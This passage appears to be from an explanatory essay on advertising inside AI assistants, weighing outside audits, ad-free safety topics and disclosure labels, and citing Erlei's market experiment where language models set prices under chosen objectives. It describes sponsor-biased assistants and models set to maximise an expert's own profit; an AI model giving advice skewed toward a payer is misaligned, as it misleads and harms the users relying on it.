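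An outside audit that compared the assistant's answers with and without a sponsor could help restore calibrated trust, but only if some companies failed it. Suppose half of all assistants are honest, and 95% of those pass. If 80% of the biased ones also pass, a certificate raises the chance that an assistant is honest from 50% to only 54%. If 10% of the biased ones pass, it raises the chance to 90%. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification made people trust an AI system more before they used it and watch it less carefully, so an easy audit could do harm. Publishing separate results for shopping and for drug warnings would give users a reason to trust the assistant on one topic while doubting it on the other.

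Keeping safety topics free of advertising, as OpenAI says it does for personal health, would directly address the woman's worry about ibuprofen. It works less well for warnings that come up during shopping. When the man asks about a sponsored ladder and the assistant tells him it won't hold him, a rule that covered only medical chats would leave that warning next to the advertisement. People would also have to know about the rule and believe it, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

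The best evidence for telling customers who gains from the advice comes from Erlei. In one version of the market Erlei studied, human experts could let a language model set their prices and choose treatments, and could pick the model's objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own profit and maximising the combined gain of expert and customer. When customers could see the objective, they moved to experts whose models served both sides, and the market did better than one with only human experts. This benefit disappeared when the objective was hidden.

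This test comes closer than the others to showing that people can tell good advisors from bad ones, because customers chose between the two and mostly got it right. But they also turned away from human experts, who had no objective to display and some of whom would presumably have treated them fairly. The experiment also guaranteed that the displayed objectives were true. Erlei notes that without some regulation, a company's statement about its model's objective may be an empty claim.

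The statement was also simpler than anything a real assistant could show. The labels in the bookshop experiment were accurate too, but they did little. One difference may be that Erlei's customers were choosing whom to consult, while the book buyers were already talking to a persuasive chatbot. If so, a company should state who gains from its advice, both before the conversation starts and beside each recommendation.

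Such labels also mark only the advice that someone paid for. An assistant could put "the manufacturer pays us if you buy this" beside the mattress and "no one pays us for this warning" beside the ibuprofen. The second label might stop distrust from spreading, but only if the company faced a heavy penalty for printing it falsely.
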